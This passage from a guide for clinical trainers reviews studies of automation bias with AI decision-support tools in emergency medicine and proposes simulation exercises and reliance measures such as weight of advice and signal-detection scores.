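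AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a study in which participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with AI notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. The article reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

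These percentages are relative to how well participants working without AI told emergencies from patients who were fine. If they had rated emergencies three points higher on average than patients who were fine, a 100% loss would remove the difference, and a 120% loss would leave them rating emergencies 0.6 points lower.

In the study described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the AI had trouble with some cases that participants found easy on their own. Participants did badly on these cases once they saw its misleading prediction. They followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the accompanying data didn't support it, and adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference. The researchers' later analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones.

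Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do, and none of the participants could look at the patient at the bedside. The worst figures describe the most misleading predictions, so they aren't an estimate of the average harm. But the study shows that putting the right data on the same screen isn't enough. In training, nurses should say what the vital signs suggest before they look at the bar.

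### When the tool says it has no answer

One possible remedy is for the tool to withhold a prediction that is likely to be wrong and tell the clinician so. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 American clinicians, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. For each, they chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids.

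Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the second group, the researchers replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the decisions for which predictions were replaced in the second group.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
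| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its level without AI. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions, and significantly more than without AI. Overall accuracy was between the levels in the other two conditions and was not significantly lower than without AI.

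The clinicians had been warned about this mistake. To continue, they had to tick a box confirming that the AI might or might not have classified the patient as having the condition, and that they should make their own assessment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still read the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Or the diagnoses the AI did show may have come to mind more easily.

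With AI, clinicians who had used decision support before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than without it, compared with 13 points more for clinicians who were new to decision support. This could mean that people learn to interpret a withheld prediction correctly. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the researchers didn't test the difference for significance.

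The experiment's conditions were also more favourable than in real practice, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions. A real tool can only estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Trainees can rehearse an explicit response to a withheld prediction, such as "It hasn't given a prediction for pneumonia, so I need to decide that myself."

### Three exercises

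**Telling false alarms from true ones.** A trainee dispatcher takes nine short calls, each with a cardiac arrest alert, and two of the alerts are true. This matches the 22% in the example, so the share of false alarms is realistic, but the exercise leaves out the many calls that raise no alert. In one call, a man says that his wife is making a terrible noise and won't wake properly. She is snoring after a seizure, so the alert is false. In another, the caller uses almost the same words, but his wife is gasping every ten seconds because she is in cardiac arrest.

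When the alert appears, the dispatcher should ask the caller to say "now" each time the patient's chest rises, while she sends help. If the breaths are regular and the patient begins to respond, the dispatcher can reduce the response. If the gaps between breaths are long or the caller can't tell, she starts giving instructions for chest compressions. The trainers should compare how quickly she asks about breathing on the first call and on the ninth, because a growing delay may be an early sign of alert fatigue.

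In one missed-alarm scenario, an emergency nurse looks after four patients while a scripted sepsis tool runs in the background. Three are stable, but the fourth, a 61-year-old man with pain from a kidney stone, is deteriorating. His breathing rate rises from 16 breaths a minute at six o'clock to 20 at seven, 24 at eight and 28 at twenty to nine, though no single rise looks dramatic. The tool can't calculate a score without a blood count, and the laboratory has rejected his sample, but the screen shows only that there are no alerts.

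The nurse should count the deteriorating patient's breathing at set times, whatever the screen shows, and compare each count with both the first and the previous one. She should also check whether the tool has a score for him. Once she notices the trend, she should send another blood sample and call the doctor without waiting for the result. The exercise also needs the stable patients, because a nurse who calls the doctor about all four patients hasn't shown that she can recognise deterioration.

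In one simulated case, an AI tool raises an alert for sudden deterioration because the sensor on a man's cold finger gives an oxygen saturation of 78%. He is in an ambulance, tired but talking. The paramedic should look at his colour and breathing, check whether the monitor shows a clear pulse wave, and move the sensor to his ear. The new reading is 97% in one version of the case and 86% in the other, where he has pneumonia as well as cold hands. A paramedic who notices the poor signal and dismisses the alert without taking a new reading would miss the pneumonia.

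Bad data can also prevent an alert. The sepsis model at Mass General Brigham treated patients with no oxygen entry as if they were breathing room air. If her mask isn't recorded, such a model could rate a woman with a saturation of 94% on high-flow oxygen as no sicker than one at 94% on room air. Trainers can simulate this by leaving the mask out of the record and scripting no alert. The trainee's task is to compare the data the tool used with the equipment on the patient, correct the record, and reassess her without waiting for the score to change.

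## Reproducing the working conditions of ambulances, dispatch centres and emergency departments

A paramedic who notices a missing oxygen entry in a quiet classroom may overlook it in a moving ambulance, where she is belted into a seat, calls are coming over the radio and the hospital is four minutes away. Trainers can't recreate every part of that journey, so they need to choose the conditions that change how she uses the AI tool.

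### Realistic equipment and realistic work

Elaborate equipment doesn't guarantee a realistic task. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration for Decision Support in Telemedicine* (Harari, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024), 20 students wore augmented-reality headsets, which add computer images to the wearer's view of the room, but their task had little in common with a paramedic's. Each student saw a three-dimensional patient in cardiac arrest and had ten minutes to choose what to do from options in the headset, with ChatGPT open on a laptop for advice. None of the students had medical training, and the researchers didn't measure how well they treated the patient, because CPR is hard to perform in the headset.

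Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) used much simpler equipment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*. Clinicians watched videos on a computer and decided what injured children needed. They heard an ambulance report and then the examination findings, one after another, while a clock ran down. A trauma team leader usually stands at the foot of the bed and listens to the same kind of report, so the videos kept the part of the job the researchers wanted to study, although they left out the team and the bedside.

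Trainers can start with the decision a clinician has to make and ask what makes it hard at work. Realistic equipment is worth paying for when it changes the task. For example, a paramedic may be unable to read a wall-mounted tablet from her seat, or may confuse the AI tool's alert tone with the heart monitor's. *Augmented Reality Learning Environment for Basic Life Support and Defibrillation Training* notes that the effect of realism on learning is still debated, but recommends building stress and mental load into the training.

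### Nine conditions

| Condition | Possible effect on the use of a tool | How to reproduce it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The clinician follows advice without checking it | Set a deadline that comes from the case, such as a road junction | Experiments with pathologists and non-clinicians |
| Interruption | She forgets that she hasn't finished a check | Make a radio call just as the recommendation appears | Reasoning only |
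| Noise | She misses an alert or mishears a reading | Play recorded sirens, alarms and voices at a safe volume | Reasoning only |
| Movement | She reads less of the screen or taps the wrong option | Belt her into a parked ambulance with the tablet in its usual place | Reasoning only |
| Fatigue | She checks less, or neglects other tasks | Run the case near the end of a shift | A laboratory experiment in which tired people checked more |
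| Partial information | She decides before an important finding arrives | Release the findings one at a time | The trauma experiment |
| Several patients | She has less attention left for checking each recommendation | Have a second patient need help at the same moment | A flight simulation with several simultaneous tasks |
| Handover | The next clinician hears the recommendation but not the doubts about it | Bring in a new clinician halfway through and allow one minute for the report | Reasoning only |
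| Lost connection | Old advice stays on the screen, or the clinician struggles without it | Freeze or blank the display | Laboratory experiments with automated aids |

Where the table says "reasoning only", trainers should use the pilot to find out whether the condition changes anything. They should also add conditions gradually, because if a paramedic misses an error during a radio call while a siren plays and a second patient shouts, nobody will know which of these distracted her.

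### Working against the clock

Time pressure has been studied more directly than most other conditions. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), 28 pathology experts assessed tissue images with and without AI advice, and with and without time pressure. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment 38 times, and good advice corrected a mistake 29 times.

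The researchers scored how closely people followed the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely). When wrong advice overturned a correct assessment, the average score was 0.58 without time pressure and 0.65 with it. The companion analysis *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) gives averages for all assessments made with AI of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. In that analysis, time pressure had no significant effect of its own on accuracy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, reports that the increase in reliance was statistically significant and that automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases.

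Relying more on a tool under time pressure can also be sensible. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed an automated face recognition system most when they had the least time, which was also when it helped them most. They didn't accept significantly more of its errors when they had less time, but the system made too few errors to settle the question.

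People also have more to gain from a tool when a deadline worsens their own judgement. *The PERFORM Study* gave obstetrics and gynaecology scenarios to resident doctors and language models. Time limits reduced the residents' accuracy from 73.2% to 49.6%, while the models' fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. The residents didn't use the models' answers, so the study can't show whether a hurried doctor would know when to follow them.

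Trainers can give some trainees a deadline and let others work through the same case without one. If the hurried group accepts more of the AI tool's wrong advice, trainers should also check whether it accepts more of the correct advice. If it does, the group may be following the tool more in general, and trainees need a way to check the advice quickly in the time available. Telling them to trust the tool less could lead them to reject correct advice too.

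### The paediatric trauma experiment

Mastrianni and colleagues studied decisions about whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. They surveyed 19 physicians and interviewed nine, then designed a display that highlighted abnormal findings and used colour to show changes in vital signs.

The researchers then recruited 35 clinicians from six US health systems, 20 in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each clinician saw 12 cases based on real patients. The researchers had picked cases in which the need for one of the treatments was close to borderline, according to a statistical model. For transfusion, two physicians decided from the records whether the child had needed blood. For neurosurgery, the correct answer was what had happened to the real patient.

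Clinicians heard each of the 12 cases as a voiceover, which lasted 91 seconds on average, and had 30 seconds after it ended to finish answering. Three cases came with no AI support, and three came with a display that summarised the findings as the clinician heard them. The other six used the same display but added a recommendation on each of the two treatments when the voiceover ended. The AI tool was scripted, and three of the 12 recommendations it gave each clinician were wrong. The clinicians knew that it could make mistakes but not how often.

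The researchers excluded one clinician's decisions because of technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people. Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?* gives the accuracy for each condition:

- 55.8% without AI support
- 56.3% with the summary alone
- 64.4% with the summary and recommendations.

The odds of a correct decision (correct decisions divided by wrong ones) were 1.80 times as high with recommendations as without support. This ratio is adjusted for differences such as the clinician's specialty and whether the decision was borderline; the raw percentages give about 1.4. Accuracy with recommendations wasn't significantly higher than with the summary alone, and neither display slowed clinicians down.

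### Many decisions came before the advice

Clinicians gave about half of their first answers after the ambulance report and the first vital signs in the emergency department, but before the examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 11% of decisions. In many cases they had moved on to the next patient before the recommendation appeared.

| Outcome | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
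|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Recommendation appeared, final decision correct | 132 | 36 |
| Recommendation appeared, final decision wrong | 69 | 34 |
| Recommendation appeared, no decision in time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared before the clinician moved on, and 34 of those decisions ended up wrong. At most eight of the 34 were commission errors, in which the clinician adopted the wrong advice. In two of these eight, the clinician switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in the other six the clinician gave a first answer after seeing the recommendation. In the remaining 26, the clinician had already chosen the wrong answer, although the advice may have discouraged some of them from reconsidering.

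Correct recommendations also had less influence than they could have had. Of the 66 wrong decisions that clinicians had made before a correct recommendation appeared, they corrected 15 and left 51 unchanged.

The recommendations may not explain the whole improvement in accuracy. Clinicians often settled on a final answer while the voiceover was still playing. These early answers were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with the summary alone, even though the two displays were identical until the voiceover ended. Part of the gap arises because early mistakes that clinicians later corrected were not counted as early final answers. But too few mistakes were corrected to explain the whole gap, so chance or differences between the cases may have contributed.

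The experiment shows that advice can arrive too late to influence a decision. The same wrong recommendation might have influenced many more people if the tool had given it in the first 20 seconds, so the result isn't evidence that wrong advice is harmless in trauma care.

### Choosing when the advice arrives

Mastrianni and colleagues describe three experiments with non-experts that help explain the role of timing. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the advice after people made a first decision, and people with more time were more willing to accept it. In both experiments, people with less time tended to stay with what came first, which was the AI's prediction in one and their own decision in the other. Swaroop and colleagues found that under time pressure,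 advice shown before the first decision led to faster answers than advice shown afterwards, with similar accuracy.

Designers of emergency tools face a trade-off between early advice and accurate advice. Early advice can still change what a team prepares, but the tool has less information to base it on. Advice given after the examination is likely to be more accurate, but by then the team may have ordered blood or called the surgeon.

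Trainers can script the same recommendation to appear early or late in a scenario. A trainee who receives wrong advice early has to revise it as new findings arrive, while one who receives correct advice late has to reopen a decision she has already made. In both cases, trainers need to note the trainee's plan just before the recommendation appears.

Partial information also makes summaries harder to use. The trauma display showed whether each recorded finding was normal, but not which findings nobody had collected yet. Few clinicians worried about the summary, and one said it should be "pretty objective". A trainer can pause the case and ask what is missing from the screen. If nobody has recorded the child's pupil size, for example, clinicians can learn little about a head injury from a display full of normal findings.

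### Measuring workload

Some simulations measure how hard people are working as well as what they decide. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of a Decision-Support Interface on Mental Workload and Stress* with 35 emergency medical technicians in Taipei who had less than three years' service. In early 2025, each technician completed two 12-minute sessions in random order. In both, they chose hospitals for up to eight simulated stroke patients, one at a time, while the researchers played distracting sounds.

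In one session the technicians used the city's current dispatch orders. In the other they entered the patient's stroke signs, location and time of onset into a web tool. The tool ranked hospitals by the patient's estimated chance of getting suitable treatment at each one, accounting for travel time.

The researchers measured workload in two ways. A chest strap recorded heart rate variability, the differences in time between heartbeats, which tend to shrink under mental strain. The main variability measure rose from 28.1 to 32.4 milliseconds with the tool, and average heart rate fell from 77.5 to 73.8 beats a minute. Some other heart measures didn't change significantly. Participants also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The average total fell from 62.5 to 35.5 out of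 100.

These results suggest that choosing a hospital felt easier with the tool. Lu and colleagues don't report whether the technicians chose the right hospitals, and the study didn't test deliberately wrong rankings. The tool may have organised the information well, or the technicians may have stopped weighing the options themselves. If a trainee reports a low workload after accepting a wrong recommendation, she may have been complacent. The sounds played in both sessions, so the study can't show whether noise affected anyone.

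Harari and colleagues also measured heart rate variability. Half their students had a one-minute audio call with a clinician who could read their conversation with ChatGPT. These students had higher variability (76.2 milliseconds compared with 68.7) and rated their trust higher (4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.8). This is evidence that a short call can reassure laypeople, but the study doesn't show that their trust was justified, because it didn't measure whether the advice led to better treatment.

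A tool may reduce one team member's workload more than another's. Cheng, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an augmented reality-based decision support system*, compared 18 resuscitation teams treating a simulated child in cardiac arrest. Nine teams used a pocket card. In the other nine, the team leader and the medication nurse wore headsets that showed prompts for their roles, and a large screen showed everyone the current and next steps. The documenting nurse entered each event on a tablet, which triggered the prompts.

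Workload was 15.0 points lower for leaders with the system and 13.7 lower for documenting nurses. The difference for medication nurses, 12.8 points, wasn't statistically significant. Leaders with the headset reported less mental demand but about ten points more physical demand. Teams with the system also scored 39.2 out of 54 for teamwork, compared with 35.8 for teams without it.

*Augmented Reality–Guided Decision Support in Simulated Pediatric Cardiac Arrest* (Siebert, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the treatment results from the same trial. Teams with the system gave the first dose of adrenaline after an average of 97 seconds, compared with 114 seconds for teams with the pocket card, but the difference wasn't significant. Only 2 of 19 intervals between doses fell outside the recommended three to five minutes for teams with the system, compared with 9 of 21 for teams with the card.

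The system followed a resuscitation guideline and didn't make AI predictions, so the trial provides little evidence about how teams handle a wrong prediction. But trainers could script a late entry into a simulation. The system's prompts depend on the documenting nurse's entries, so if she records a dose two minutes late, the next prompt could be late too.

### Tired staff

A laboratory experiment in Berlin found that people checked an automated aid more carefully when they were tired. It used the same simulated life-support system as the space capsule experiments on first failures. Thirty-two engineering students each did one session during the day and another between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed faults correctly until near the end of the second session, when it gave its first wrong diagnosis.

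Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with only one of the 16 who received it at night. At night, students opened 97% of the readings they needed to check the aid, compared with 92% during the day, and took about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. The researchers think the students knew they were impaired and tried harder to avoid mistakes.

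That effort made the students slower at night on a second task, clicking on an icon whenever it appeared, and they rated their workload higher. An emergency nurse on a night shift may not be able to delay other tasks in this way. She may also have slept badly for a week, whereas the students had missed a single night. The experiment is no reason to assume that tired clinicians will check a tool more carefully.

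To study fatigue, trainers can compare one group of staff at the start of a shift with another at the end, so that nobody sees the case twice. The exercise should include routine radio calls or a second patient, because a nurse might check the AI tool perfectly while neglecting other tasks. Staff who stay late for an exercise should not have to drive home afterwards.

### Rehearsing an outage

The Berlin students also had to work without the aid at the end of each session. Some had used an aid that only diagnosed the fault, while others had used one that also carried out the repair steps once they approved them. Only the students whose aid carried out repairs had more difficulty returning to manual work at night than during the day. An outage may therefore be hardest for tired staff whose tool normally performs most of the task for them.

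There is little direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills by relying on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that studies seldom raised the problem and none had tested it systematically over time. A service that runs outage exercises would at least learn whether its own staff can manage without AI.

An outage can leave the screen blank or freeze it on old information. It can also stop the alerts without changing anything visible, as happened to dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial.

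In one invented exercise, a trainee dispatcher takes six calls with a scripted tool that transcribes speech and raises cardiac arrest alerts. At the start of the third call, the transcript freezes and the alerts stop. The caller says his father has collapsed and is "breathing a bit". The trainee should ask the standard questions about consciousness and breathing, start the response and tell her supervisor that the tool has stopped. The supervisor, played by a trainer, asks which earlier calls might need reviewing.

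During the fifth call, the software restarts and shows a delayed alert from the third. The dispatcher has to check which call the alert belongs to before acting, or she might tell the wrong caller to start chest compressions. She also has to record what she learned while the software was down, because the transcript will have a gap.

Some trainees should take the same six calls without the tool from the start. If they also miss the cardiac arrest, the service needs to teach the standard questions better. If only the trainees who lost the tool miss the arrest, the problem is more likely to be the switch to working without the tool.

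### Colleagues who trust or distrust the tool

Members of the same team may disagree about whether to use the tool at all. After the trauma experiment, 18 of the 35 clinicians said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some of the 12 thought the tool missed important details, and others didn't trust it because they didn't know how it had been trained. An emergency physician found conflicting advice useful because it made them stop and think, while a surgeon called the experience "discomfiting".

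Some clinicians worried that if they went against the AI's recommendation, colleagues might distrust them or they might face legal action. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. The experiment tested people one at a time, so it can't show how a team would settle such a disagreement.

Trainers can use confederates to find out how a colleague's opinion of the AI tool affects the trainee, as the Imperial College researchers did with their scripted nurse. One confederate might say, "The computer's seen more of these than we have." Another might say, "Ignore that thing, it's always wrong." Each should speak both when the tool is right and when it is wrong. The hard cases are a trusting colleague with a wrong tool and a distrustful colleague with a correct one, because the trainee has to disagree with the colleague to reach the right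 decision.

The trainee should explain her decision with something about the patient that the team can check, such as "His pressure has dropped since that came up", rather than "I don't trust it", which invites an argument about the technology. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that hospitals define each team member's authority and responsibility when they adopt a tool. Trainers should explain these rules in the briefing, so that a junior doctor knows whether she can stop a treatment or has to call a senior.

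### A 15-minute ambulance case

This invented case combines a deadline, an interruption, noise, a lost connection and a handover. A paramedic and her partner, who is a confederate, attend a 71-year-old woman with a possible stroke. An actor plays the patient, and the ambulance stays parked.

The crew's protocol uses four signs: eyes turned to one side, a drooping face, a weak arm and disturbed speech. Patients with one or two signs go to the nearest stroke hospital, and those with three or four go to a more distant centre that can remove clots. The scripted tool applies the same rule to whatever the crew has entered.

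| Time | Event | What the paramedic should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The crew enters a living room with a loud television. The woman's son says her speech changed 20 minutes ago, while he was talking to her | Turn the television down and confirm the time with him |
| 1:30 | The woman has a drooping face and slurred speech but can hold up both arms. Her blood sugar is normal | Check all four signs and tell her partner which hospital she would choose |
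| 3:30 | The partner enters the findings, and the tool recommends the nearest stroke hospital | Compare this with her plan and accept it |
| 5:00 | The radio asks for an arrival time while she is asking about blood thinners | Answer briefly, then return to the question |
| 6:30 | They move to the ambulance. She belts herself in, her partner takes the driver's seat, and the engine noise starts | Keep the patient and the tablet in view |
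| 8:00 | The woman's right arm drops and her eyes turn to the left | Repeat the four checks and find that she now has all four signs |
| 8:30 | The tablet loses its connection and keeps showing the nearest hospital, with the time of the last update in small type | Notice that the recommendation is older than the new signs |
| 9:30 | The partner calls back, "It still says the nearest one. Left at the lights?" He needs an answer within a minute | Send him to the clot-removal centre and say why |
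| 11:00 | A trainer answers the phone as the stroke nurse at the centre | Report the signs, when they changed and any blood thinners |
| 12:30 | The connection returns, but the tool still recommends the nearest hospital because nobody has entered the new signs | Enter them and check that the recommendation changes |
| 13:30 | The trainers skip the rest of the journey. A nurse takes over with the first recommendation on her screen | Explain why the crew came to this hospital |
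| 15:00 | The case ends | Fill in the workload questionnaire before the debriefing |

The tool's first recommendation is correct when it appears but becomes wrong as the patient gets worse. A paramedic who checked it carefully at 3:30 can still make a commission error by following it at 9:30 without checking it again.

In a second version, the woman's signs don't change at 8:00. The connection still fails, and the partner says, "That tablet's frozen. Forget it, let's go to the big centre." The old recommendation is still correct, so the paramedic should repeat the four checks and keep to the nearest hospital. Each version should be given to different crews. A crew that has learned to distrust every frozen screen will do well in the first version but badly in the second.

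The events happen at the listed times whatever the paramedic does, as in Cheng and colleagues' 12-minute cardiac arrest scenario. If she hasn't answered by 10:30, her partner turns towards the nearest hospital, but she can still tell him to change course. Cheng and colleagues' actors answered questions but gave no clinical advice. The partner should do the same, apart from his scripted line, so that every crew gets the same amount of help.

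Trainers can also run the case for a few crews without the engine noise and the radio call. If these crews overlook the old recommendation just as often, the small type on the tablet is a more likely cause than the distractions.

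## Measuring whether a clinician relies on the tool appropriately

Trainers can learn little about how a paramedic uses the tool from one choice of hospital in the stroke case. She may have picked the right hospital because she repeated the four checks, or because she distrusts tablets in general. Trainers need her decisions from several cases, including some where the tool's advice is right and some where it is wrong.

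### Four outcomes and two rates

Each decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the tool | Clinician departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | Warranted acceptance | Under-reliance |
| Tool wrong | Commission error | Warranted override |

Suppose three triage nurses each assess 100 patients to decide who can wait. The tool is right about 90 of the patients and wrong about 10.

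| | Nurse A | Nurse B | Nurse C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 90 | 80 | 74 |
| Rejected right advice | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| Followed wrong advice | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 76% |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| Override rate | 0% | 18% | 18% |

Nurse A has the best accuracy, although she never caught an error and may not have looked at any patients. Nurses B and C have identical agreement and override rates, but B caught eight errors and C caught two. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a tool is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%.

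Researchers still often measure accuracy and agreement. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance; 16 reported accuracy and eight reported agreement. In many of the experiments, participants also rated their trust in the AI, but someone can trust a tool highly just because it tends to agree with her.

The share of wrong advice each nurse rejected and the share of right advice each one followed together describe the nurses better. Nurse A scores 0% and 100%, B scores 80% and 89%, and C scores 20% and 82%. C is worse than B on both. Whether A or B did better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. B made eight fewer commission errors than A but rejected right advice ten more times, so B did better if a commission error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as an unwarranted rejection. Commission errors in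 triage probably are that harmful, because a septic patient left in the waiting room can die.

### What the clinician thought first

Even these rates can't show whether the tool changed anyone's mind. A nurse who follows right advice may have reached the same answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record a decision before the advice appears and another one afterwards, then calculate two rates from the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed:

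Correct switching = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

Correct persistence = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose a nurse sees 24 patients, and the tool is right about 16 of them. Her first answer is wrong for six of those 16, and she switches to the tool's answer for three, so her correct switching is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. The tool is wrong about the other eight. Her first answer is right for five of them, and she keeps it for four, so her correct persistence is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. She usually keeps her own answer when she is right and the tool is wrong, but she also often keeps it when she is wrong and the tool is right.

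Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked 200 people recruited online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without explanations from the AI, correct persistence was 72% and correct switching was 30%. Adding explanations raised correct switching to 39% and left correct persistence about the same. Final accuracy was 54% without explanations and 56% with them, so measuring accuracy alone would have barely revealed the change. The participants were laypeople and the AI was wrong half the time, so the percentages themselves can't be applied to a hospital.

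The nurse's rates come from only 11 of her 24 patients, because her first answer matched the tool's for the other 13. She and the tool were both wrong about three of those 13, as happened when the paramedic already planned to leave the man in his kitchen and the tool recommended the same. Neither rate includes these mistakes, so trainers should count them separately and note whether she checked anything after the tool agreed with her.

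Schemmer and colleagues also propose that, as a group, people using the AI should do better than either people alone or the AI alone. Swedish dispatchers would have failed this demanding standard. They did somewhat better with their tool than without it, but the tool alone would have done better still.

### How far a dose moved

Doses need another measure, because a physician can move part of the way towards the advice. The usual one is the *weight of advice*:

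Weight of advice = (final dose − initial dose) ÷ (advised dose − initial dose)

The physician treating the man with sepsis and a weak heart plans to give 250 ml of fluid. The tool recommends 2,000 ml, and she then gives 600 ml. The weight of advice is (600 − 250) ÷ (2,000 − 250), or 0.2, where 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it completely.

The formula gives no score if her first dose equals the tool's, because it would divide by zero. It can also give a score below 0 or above 1. If she cuts her dose to 200 ml after seeing the advice, the score is about −0.03. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* follows the common practice of rounding such scores to 0 or 1. Rounding may suit a psychology experiment, but a trainer would want to know why the physician moved away from the advice. She may have gone back and listened to his lungs, for example.

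An average can also mislead, because 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the tool's advice or that half the group ignored it and half copied it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* raises this problem and gives 0.3 as the typical average in studies of advice. Trainees whose scores will be compared should also hear the same briefing, because the way trainers describe the tool matters. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 sets of data and found that people moved 32% of the way towards advice when the adviser was described as low in quality and 48% when the adviser was described as high in quality.

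A high weight of advice can be appropriate even when the advice is wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that people can improve a numerical answer by moving towards imperfect advice. Suppose the expert panel thinks a patient needs 1,000 ml. The physician plans 500 ml, the tool recommends 1,200 ml, and she settles on 920 ml. The weight of advice is 0.6, and her error has fallen from 500 ml to 80 ml. Trainers should record the distance from the panel's dose alongside the weight of advice.

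### Telling good advice from bad

A physician who stops most unsafe recommendations may be good at recognising them, or she may stop most recommendations of any kind. Signal detection theory separates the two. Its measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart is called *d′* ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of unsafe recommendations stopped) − z(share of safe recommendations stopped)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the Imperial College simulation, where physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, d′ is 0.95 − (−0.55), or about 1.5. A d′ of 0 would mean they stopped both kinds at the same rate.

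A group that stopped 54% of unsafe recommendations and 8% of safe ones would also have a d′ of about 1.5. It would be just as good at telling the two apart but much more reluctant to intervene. Teaching that group to recognise unsafe doses might achieve less than discussing with them when a doubt is strong enough to act on.

The calculation assumes that the apparent danger of safe and unsafe recommendations follows two bell curves of equal width. It also treats 38 physicians as if they were one person. Pooling people with different thresholds tends to give a lower d′ than they would have individually. The physicians can't be scored individually because each saw only two unsafe recommendations, and a physician who stopped both would have a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite.

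The same two percentages give a very different picture if unsafe advice is rare. A third of the Imperial recommendations were unsafe, and about 59% of the physicians' stops were warranted. Suppose instead that only 5% are unsafe, which makes 50 in every 1,000:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 41.5 | 275.5 | 317 |
| Not stopped | 8.5 | 674.5 | 683 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

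Only 41.5 of the 317 stops, or about 13%, would be warranted. This assumes that physicians would stop the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations at work as in the simulation. They probably wouldn't, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and physicians might also lose patience with stopping good advice. But a hospital whose physicians stop nearly a third of a tool's recommendations shouldn't conclude that nearly a third were unsafe.

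In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a similar separation and relate it to how serious each mistake is. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. For example, a nurse and the tool might disagree on ten triage decisions with two options each, and the tool might be right in six. If the evidence in each case shows which of them is right, an ideal nurse would follow the tool in those six cases and get all ten right.

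One nurse follows the tool all ten times and gets six right. Nobody who always follows it could do better, so her whole loss comes from following it too often. Another nurse follows it six times, in four cases where it is right and two where it is wrong. She also gets six right, but her whole loss comes from choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that a clinician who misjudges how often the tool is right may only need its accuracy figures, while one who can't tell which cases it gets right may need to process the evidence more carefully.

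### The same mistake without the tool

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the tool might have made that mistake anyway, because difficult cases lead to errors by both people and software. Trainers therefore need to know how often clinicians make the same mistake without seeing the tool's advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without visible diagnostic suggestions from an AI assistant. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model while the assistant listened. The physicians could see its suggestions in 140 consultations. In the other 120, the assistant still produced suggestions but did not show them.

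| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations in which the AI's main suggestion was wrong | 51 | 47 |
| Physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |

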